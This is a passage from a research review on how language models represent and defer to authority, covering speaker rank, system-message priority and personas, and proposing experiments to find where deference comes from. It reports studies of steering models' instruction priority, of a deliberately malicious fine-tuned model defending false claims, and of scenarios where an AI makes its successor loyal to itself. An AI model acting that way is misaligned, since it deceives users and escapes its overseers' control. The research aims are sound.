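Their method, V-Steer, first estimates which attention heads give the wrong instruction more influence on the first word of the reply. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the instruction that should win by 3.5 and those of the other instruction by 0.25. With short prompts, this raised the share of conflicts in which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%.

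The researchers also used the method to counteract the effect of social rank, strengthening the intern's instruction and weakening the chief executive's. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the chief executive in 14.9% of replies, down from 42.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 7.8%, down from 34.2%. The method had similar effects for journals and majorities.

Controlling both message priority and social rank with one method doesn't show that they share a mechanism. The words to strengthen must be specified in advance, and the method selects the heads afresh for every prompt. Almost any instruction should gain influence if its value vectors become 14 times as large relative to its rival's. The choice of heads also hardly affected obedience. Editing every head produced 83.9% in the short-prompt test, compared with 83.5% for the selected heads, although it led to more repetitive, broken replies. Zeng and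 colleagues leave open whether the selected heads form stable circuits for role priority. Their results do show that both kinds of conflict pass through attention, which is how any instruction in a prompt affects the reply.

### What a persona changes inside the model

The experiments so far vary the rank of a speaker or the place of a message. Role authority is harder to study because giving the model a role may change the signals that researchers are trying to measure. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona the model has adopted. These differences go along with differences in how well probes and steering work. A probe for assertiveness trained on the default assistant might therefore misread the same model when it plays a chief physician. If the probe scored the chief higher than a trainee,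 the model might be more assertive as the chief, or the probe might work better for that role.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers that best separate personas. They used statements that fit or don't fit 14 types of person, covering personality, ethics and politics. In three models, the activations for the two sets of statements differed most in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the method identified 17.6% of activations as informative about all five ethical outlooks, and 9.4% as informative about all four political outlooks. So the model seems to represent political outlooks somewhat more distinctly than ethical ones.

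The models processed these statements without role-playing the people who might have made them, and Cintas and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see what changed. A model also prepares its next word in the late layers, so statements that lead to different continuations would separate there anyway. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Zeng's, whose probes already worked at layer 10, because the two studies tested for different information at different points in the text.

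*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a role changes what a model treats as true. When a model playing a trainee accepts a physician's wrong answer, it might be acting out deference, or the role might have led it to treat the answer as true.

Researchers gave 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. For each persona, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and false statements on similar topics the person would have rejected. They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model make one of the false claims the person would have believed, then told it that many experts disagreed.

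| Treatment of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim | Used the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training with DPO and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The malicious model had no historical persona, so its row covers other false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. With the lightest training, the model spoke as Darwin almost perfectly, but its score for the aether barely changed. A system prompt made the model identify as the person in every test, but Sturgeon and colleagues again found little change in its representation of truth.

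However, every method lowered scores less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for falsehoods the person would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell these two kinds of falsehood apart, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. The model therefore seems to represent what the person would endorse separately from what is true.

The researchers acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds. Before the model was trained on in-character answers, the historical falsehoods scored about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements. The test of whether a model defends its claims is also less neutral than it appears, because the challenge "many experts disagree" appeals to speaker authority. When challenged, the model playing Darwin withdrew the claim about the aether and said that he was no physicist. The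 model might have known that the claim was false, or it might have been playing a modest naturalist who defers to experts even on something he believes.

### How much the three kinds of authority share

Different forms of speaker authority have the most in common. Directions for reliable sources, evidence and majorities can be substituted for one another, and those for a source and a self-described expert overlap heavily. These forms still have separate effects, so training a model to resist its users may not stop it from accepting claims from a website that calls itself verified. The results also do not show that the shared part represents rank, because a model could defer to a physician for the same reason that it relies on a citation.

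Speaker authority and message priority probably share less, partly because a speaker's standing affects which claims the model accepts, while a message's place in the input affects which instructions it follows. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could ignore a document's instructions and still accept its false claims. They also found that removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong answer by about 20 to 31 points when the endorsement appeared in a system message or a retrieved document. The signal for a credible source thus seems to work in different parts of the input. An instruction from a chief executive is a mixed case because it comes with a social reason to follow it. Zeng's probes suggest that Llama-3.1-8B handles such instructions differently from system messages, but this is uncertain because the two also differ in format.

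Role authority is the least understood of the three. None of these experiments compares a model's activations when it plays a chief physician or a trainee with its activations when it reads their opinions. There is some reason to expect these activations to differ. In Kumar and Chopra's five model families, the authority direction was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis, and removing the axis had little effect on agreement with wrong sources. Deference to a source therefore doesn't seem to depend on how far the model is from its default character, although the axis doesn't measure rank. Sturgeon and colleagues' results also suggest that a role can change what a model says without much changing what it treats as true. A model's firmness when playing a chief physician could therefore come from its representation of how such a person behaves, while its trust in a physician's hint comes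 from an estimate of who is likely to be right.

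## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Changing one part of a model's training while keeping the rest fixed could show where an authority gap comes from. Researchers have already done this for other behaviours, including cognitive biases and gender bias, and most of the methods would also work for rank.

The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Learned from human text | Instruction and preference training | Prompts and measurements |
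|---|---|---|---|
| Matched scenes in untuned base models | Clear gap | Little or no gap | Gap only if the scene describes conduct |
| Cross-tuning | Gap follows the base model, or is similar throughout | Gap follows the dataset | Gap depends mostly on the wording of the test |
| Tuning without role instructions | Gap remains | Gap mostly disappears | Gap depends mostly on the wording of the test |
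| Invented ranks | Gap in base models and assistants | Gap only after tuning | Gap only if the prompt hints at who should win |
| Titles only, scored blind | Gap remains | Gap remains, but grows if the prompt adds an order | Gap mostly disappears |
| Changed pretraining text, same tuning | Gap changes | Little change | Little change |
| Removing a base model's direction from its assistant | Gap shrinks | Little change | Result varies with the wording |

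Each explanation could be partly right, so the size of each effect matters. Some tests separate only two of the views. For example, a gap that remains when only the titles differ and scoring is blind would count against the measurement view, but it could come from either stage of training.

### Cross-tuning with an authority gap

Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases followed the base model more than the instruction dataset, but they didn't test deference to rank or include preference training. An experiment on authority would tune base models A and B on datasets X and Y, each with its own preference data, and measure the gap in all four assistants. Here are two invented sets of results, in percentage points:

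| Assistant | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| A tuned on X | 30 | 30 |
| A tuned on Y | 26 | 10 |
| B tuned on X | 12 | 28 |
| B tuned on Y | 8 | 12 |

The base-model effect is A's average gap minus B's, and the tuning effect is X's average gap minus Y's. For the first result,

base-model effect = (30 + 26)/2 − (12 + 8)/2 = 28 − 10 = 18

tuning effect = (30 + 12)/2 − (26 + 8)/2 = 21 − 17 = 4.

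For the second,

base-model effect = (30 + 10)/2 − (28 + 12)/2 = 20 − 20 = 0

tuning effect = (30 + 28)/2 − (10 + 12)/2 = 29 − 11 = 18.

The first result favours the learned-from-text view and the second favours the training view, provided the differences are larger than those between random seeds. Suppose that repeating the same tuning with different seeds gives gaps with a standard deviation of 5 points. With n runs of each combination, either effect has a standard error of 5/√n, which is 2.9 points for three runs. An effect of 18 points is then about six standard errors from zero, but an effect of 4 points is only 1.4 and could easily be chance. Bringing the standard error below 2 points would take seven runs of each combination.

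Averages can also hide an effect that appears only when a particular base model is tuned on a particular dataset. If the gap were 30 for A tuned on X and 10 for the other three combinations, the base-model and tuning effects would both average 10, as if each contributed separately.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an effect of this kind. It compares an ordinary base model with one trained on the invented persona's reflections throughout pretraining, after tuning both on the same requests with either ordinary answers or answers in the persona's voice. The persona pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas only when the tuning answers matched the persona. An experimenter should therefore report all four gaps as well as the averages.

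To measure the effect of what X and Y have in common, the experimenter also needs the gaps in the untuned base models and a third dataset, Z, with no role instructions. In both of these invented cases, the results for X and Y are the same as in the first example:

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on X | Tuned on Y | Tuned on Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: A | 24 | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Case 1: B | 6 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
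| Case 2: A | 3 | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Case 2: B | 1 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The base-model effect across X and Y is 18 in both cases. In case 1, most of the gap existed before tuning. In case 2, training on role instructions produced nearly all of it, and A learned the habit more readily than B. The experimenter should check that the models tuned on Z can still play a role unrelated to rank, such as a pirate. If they can't play any role, their small gaps are weak evidence about authority.

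The experiment should also test all the models in the same format, one that works for a base model, such as continuing the matched hospital scenes. Otherwise, a difference between the untuned and tuned models could come from the change of format.

### Ranks that exist only in the prompt

To turn the earlier example of the tosk and the velmar into a full test, an experimenter would invent seven such titles and describe only how neighbouring ranks treat each other. Two people whose ranks the text never compares directly would then disagree about something with no right answer, such as the colour of a banner. The gap is the difference in how often the model sides with a person between when they hold the higher title and when they hold the lower one. Reassigning the titles to ranks in every prompt would prevent the sound of a word from affecting the result.

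The test needs two controls. The first is to ask the model who outranks whom, since a model that can't identify the ranking can't defer to it. The second is to repeat the test with an order unrelated to authority, such as height. If the model sides with taller people as often as with higher-ranking ones, it favours whoever comes first in any order.

A gap in base models would support the learned-from-text view, and one that appears only after tuning would favour the training view. If the models can state the order but show no gap, they may have learned only associations with particular titles.

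The closest experiments test whether models can work out an order, but not whether they defer to anyone. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared familiar orders, such as countries by population, with new ones, such as invented people by height. For the new orders, the prompt gave only the relations between neighbouring items. In 15 of 18 language models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in familiar orders and fell with distance in new ones. One would expect this if the models read familiar ranks off a stored scale but work through new ones step by step.

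Experiments that changed Qwen3-32B's activations supported this explanation. Erasing the direction that encoded the population of US states made the model worse at comparing states from memory, but it could still reason to the right answer when the prompt supplied an order. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the prompt had the opposite effect.

A model could therefore use a different mechanism in the velmar test from the one that makes it defer to a chief physician. Comparing quick answers with step-by-step ones, at several distances between ranks, would help to show whether it does. So would reversing a familiar hierarchy, for example in a story where trainees command chief physicians. When Russin and colleagues reversed familiar orders, models usually did worse than when the prompt agreed with what they had learned, but reasoning improved their answers in 98 of 110 combinations of model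 and topic. A model might likewise side with the chief physician in a quick answer and with the trainee after reasoning.

The height control matters because finding a scale of rank inside a model wouldn't show that the scale represents social authority. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small networks only on comparisons between neighbouring items in a hidden order. The networks arranged the items in order along a single line, although the training data contained nothing about people. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) explains why this can happen. If a network gives each item its own score, it can compare any two items, including pairs it has never seen together.

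### Titles without descriptions

To separate a title from the demand characteristics that often come with it, an experimenter can vary the two independently. Suppose a chief physician and a trainee each appear in a decisive and a hesitant version, and the replies oppose the patient's discharge at these invented rates:

| | Decisive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Chief physician | 80% | 45% |
| Trainee | 72% | 38% |

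The gap between the decisive chief and the hesitant trainee is 42 points. The title contributes (80 + 45)/2 − (72 + 38)/2 = 7.5 points, and the description contributes the other 34.5. A third pair of prompts with titles but no descriptions would show whether the title has a similar effect on its own. The scorer shouldn't know which role produced each reply.

With 100 replies to each of the four prompts, the standard error of the title effect is about 5 points, so an effect of 7.5 points could be chance. Detecting effects this small takes more replies, and 400 per prompt would halve the error. The replies should also cover many different scenes, because repeating one scene 400 times would mostly measure the model's response to that scene.

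If the gap disappears with titles only, the descriptions produced it. If it remains, the experimenter can add the instruction proposed earlier, that the trainee's judgement takes precedence, to check whether obedience explains the gap.

In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) added, removed and swapped occupational titles in disputes that six recent models had to settle. In one test, the models decided which of two injured people should get the only sleeping bag after a disaster. Lee varied whether the prompt called them a surgeon and a nurse, and whether one had a medical report. The effect of the titles depended on the report in two of the five models that Lee could analyse this way, but in opposite directions. In another test, models tended to protect a student who had a medical report, but this pattern disappeared or reversed when the opposing professor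 had the same report.

A title may therefore not favour one side by a fixed amount, so experimenters should measure the gap with several sets of surrounding facts. Lee also found that titles and reports changed how often models refused to choose. Experimenters should count refusals as a separate outcome, because leaving them out could create or hide a gap. The sleeping-bag test doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because an injured hand matters more in a surgeon's work than in many other jobs.

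### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct test of the learned-from-text view is to train two models on text that differs only in what it says about authority. The closest experiment concerns text about AI. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of a corpus, then gave each model situations with a safe and an unsafe option, such as one where an AI decides whether to make its successor loyal to itself.

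| Pretraining text | Unsafe choices | Unsafe choices on topics with no added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text, and all four models had the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made unsafe choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that pretraining text can influence an assistant's behaviour after post-training.

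Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer unsafe choices after post-training than the ordinary model did. An experiment on authority should therefore test the models before and after post-training.

Removing text about authority would be much harder than removing text about AI. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed about 8% of pretraining documents to keep a model from learning one hazardous area of biology. Rank appears in far more text, often without a job title, as when one person waits for another to speak. A filter strict enough to catch most of it would also remove much of what the model could learn about medicine, law and the army. If the gap then shrank, the cause might be that the model no longer knew what a chief physician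 does.

Even a thorough filter might not remove the behaviour, because a model that had read little about authority might still defer once the prompt explained who was in charge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use information removed from their training data when a prompt supplied it. The prompts in this test should therefore use titles only.

Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical ability from models this way, with less damage to other abilities. But a filter can also remove an ability without removing the examples of it. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), small models could lose a rare grammatical rule when the statistics of the surrounding text changed, even though the text still contained every example of the rule.

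Swapping roles would avoid some of these problems. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, then repeated a short stretch of OLMo 2's pretraining on the edited text. This reduced the model's gender bias. An experimenter could similarly swap "chief physician" and "trainee", so that trainees give the orders. The edited text would keep nearly the same words and subjects. If the gap shrank or reversed for physicians but not for army officers, whose titles were left alone, the pretraining text would be a likely cause.

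The swap would also make trainees look more experienced, so it couldn't separate the effect of rank from that of expertise. One short stretch of edited text also wouldn't cancel the effect of everything the model had read before. In a related experiment on factual learning, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either half eliminated the learning, but it changed between 17% and 44% of the documents.

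Adding text to the training data gives more control than removing it. An experimenter could train one model on data that includes documents where people with one invented title defer to people with another, "velmar", and train a second model on the same data with the titles swapped. If the text is responsible for the deference, the two assistants should defer to opposite titles after identical tuning. The models would have learned these titles in training, so the test prompt wouldn't need to explain them, as it would for the invented ranks described earlier.

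*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests a way to test role authority. In its training stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. After training, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed this preference. Fine-tuned base models also took on the habits of characters who resembled the persona they were playing.

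To adapt this to rank, an experimenter could write stories in which senior characters talk about bees and junior ones about crows, with both equally helpful. The experimenter would then give the model a role that never appeared in the stories, such as admiral or apprentice. If the model talked about bees as an admiral and crows as an apprentice, it would be connecting its role with the characters' rank. The same result in a base model would mean that the connection predates post-training. The researchers did find one effect related to status. The assistant adopted more of the behaviour of characters at elite universities than of otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

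### Moving a direction between models and tasks

A direction that exists in a base model can help show what post-training inherited. An experimenter would calculate two directions in the base model, one from scenes where the speaker is senior or junior, and another from scenes where a senior or junior person gives an opinion to someone else. The experimenter would then remove each direction from the tuned assistant and measure both kinds of authority gap.

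Suppose the assistant's role gap and speaker gap are both 20 points. If removing the base model's role direction cut the role gap to 8 but left the speaker gap at 18, the assistant would be using something learned in pretraining for its own role and mostly something else for other people's rank. If both gaps fell to 8, a shared signal for authority would be more likely. If neither gap changed, the assistant might not use the direction, or the experimenter might have removed it in the wrong place. Location could matter in the same way for Joswin and colleagues, who found almost no effect from an average vector but added it at only one point in the network.

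Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closest to this test with OLMo-3, although they added directions instead of removing them and didn't study authority. They also found that directions for malice taken from character descriptions, dialogue and narration each increased malice in the other two formats, although the effect of a dialogue direction on narration could have been due to chance. A direction for rank should pass the same check, because one that fails may represent only the format of a scene.

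A direction may not keep its full effect when it is moved from one model to another. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained to improve mathematics in instruction-tuned models kept only 28% to 38% of the usual benefit when researchers moved them to the corresponding base models. A weak effect on the authority gap could therefore be evidence of a shared direction, if random directions of the same size had no effect.

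### Models and costs

Several groups have released enough material for these tests. Olmo 3 has public versions from every stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with public weights, intermediate versions, data pipelines and training code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller release covering every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues and the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* team have also published their models, so anyone could measure authority gaps in them without new pretraining. Repeating part of a pretraining run also requires the text in its original order and the optimiser's saved state, which OLMo 2 provides.

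Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each base model, which read about 550 billion tokens. That is about 36 hours per billion tokens, which gives these rough estimates for models of similar size:

| Test | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Invented ranks, or titles only | Thousands of replies, with no training |
| Moving directions | Running an open model, with no training |
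| Adding documents in a final billion tokens of pretraining | 36 hours per model, plus about 145 for instruction tuning |
| Cross-tuning two base models on three datasets, three times each | About 2,600 hours, plus preference training |
| Changing text throughout pretraining | 20,000 hours per model |

Swapping roles in a short stretch of pretraining would take much less compute than a full run, since Nadkarni and colleagues retrained their models for only 150 to 500 steps. Documents added late in pretraining can also work well. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' models made unsafe choices 13.2% of the time if they were trained on the helpful documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they were trained on them only in the final 1%.

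Experiments on small models take even less compute but may miss an effect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the intervention improved choices in moral dilemmas by about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

### Combining the tests

No single test is enough, because each can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to authority. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and removing a direction can make the model worse in general. Changing the pretraining text can remove medical knowledge along with deference.

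The two tests have different weaknesses, so each can check the other. If swapping titles in the pretraining text reversed the gap without harming medical accuracy, loss of knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for the reversal. If removing the base model's direction for rank then closed the gap in the assistant, the two results together would be evidence of both where the behaviour came from and how the model produces it.

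A sensible first experiment would use only titles and score the responses blind, which costs little. If behaviour no longer differs between roles, the more expensive experiments are unnecessary. If it still differs, running the same test on published base models and their tuned versions would show whether the difference appears before or after post-training. That result would help decide whether to spend the larger budget on changing the pretraining text or the tuning data.
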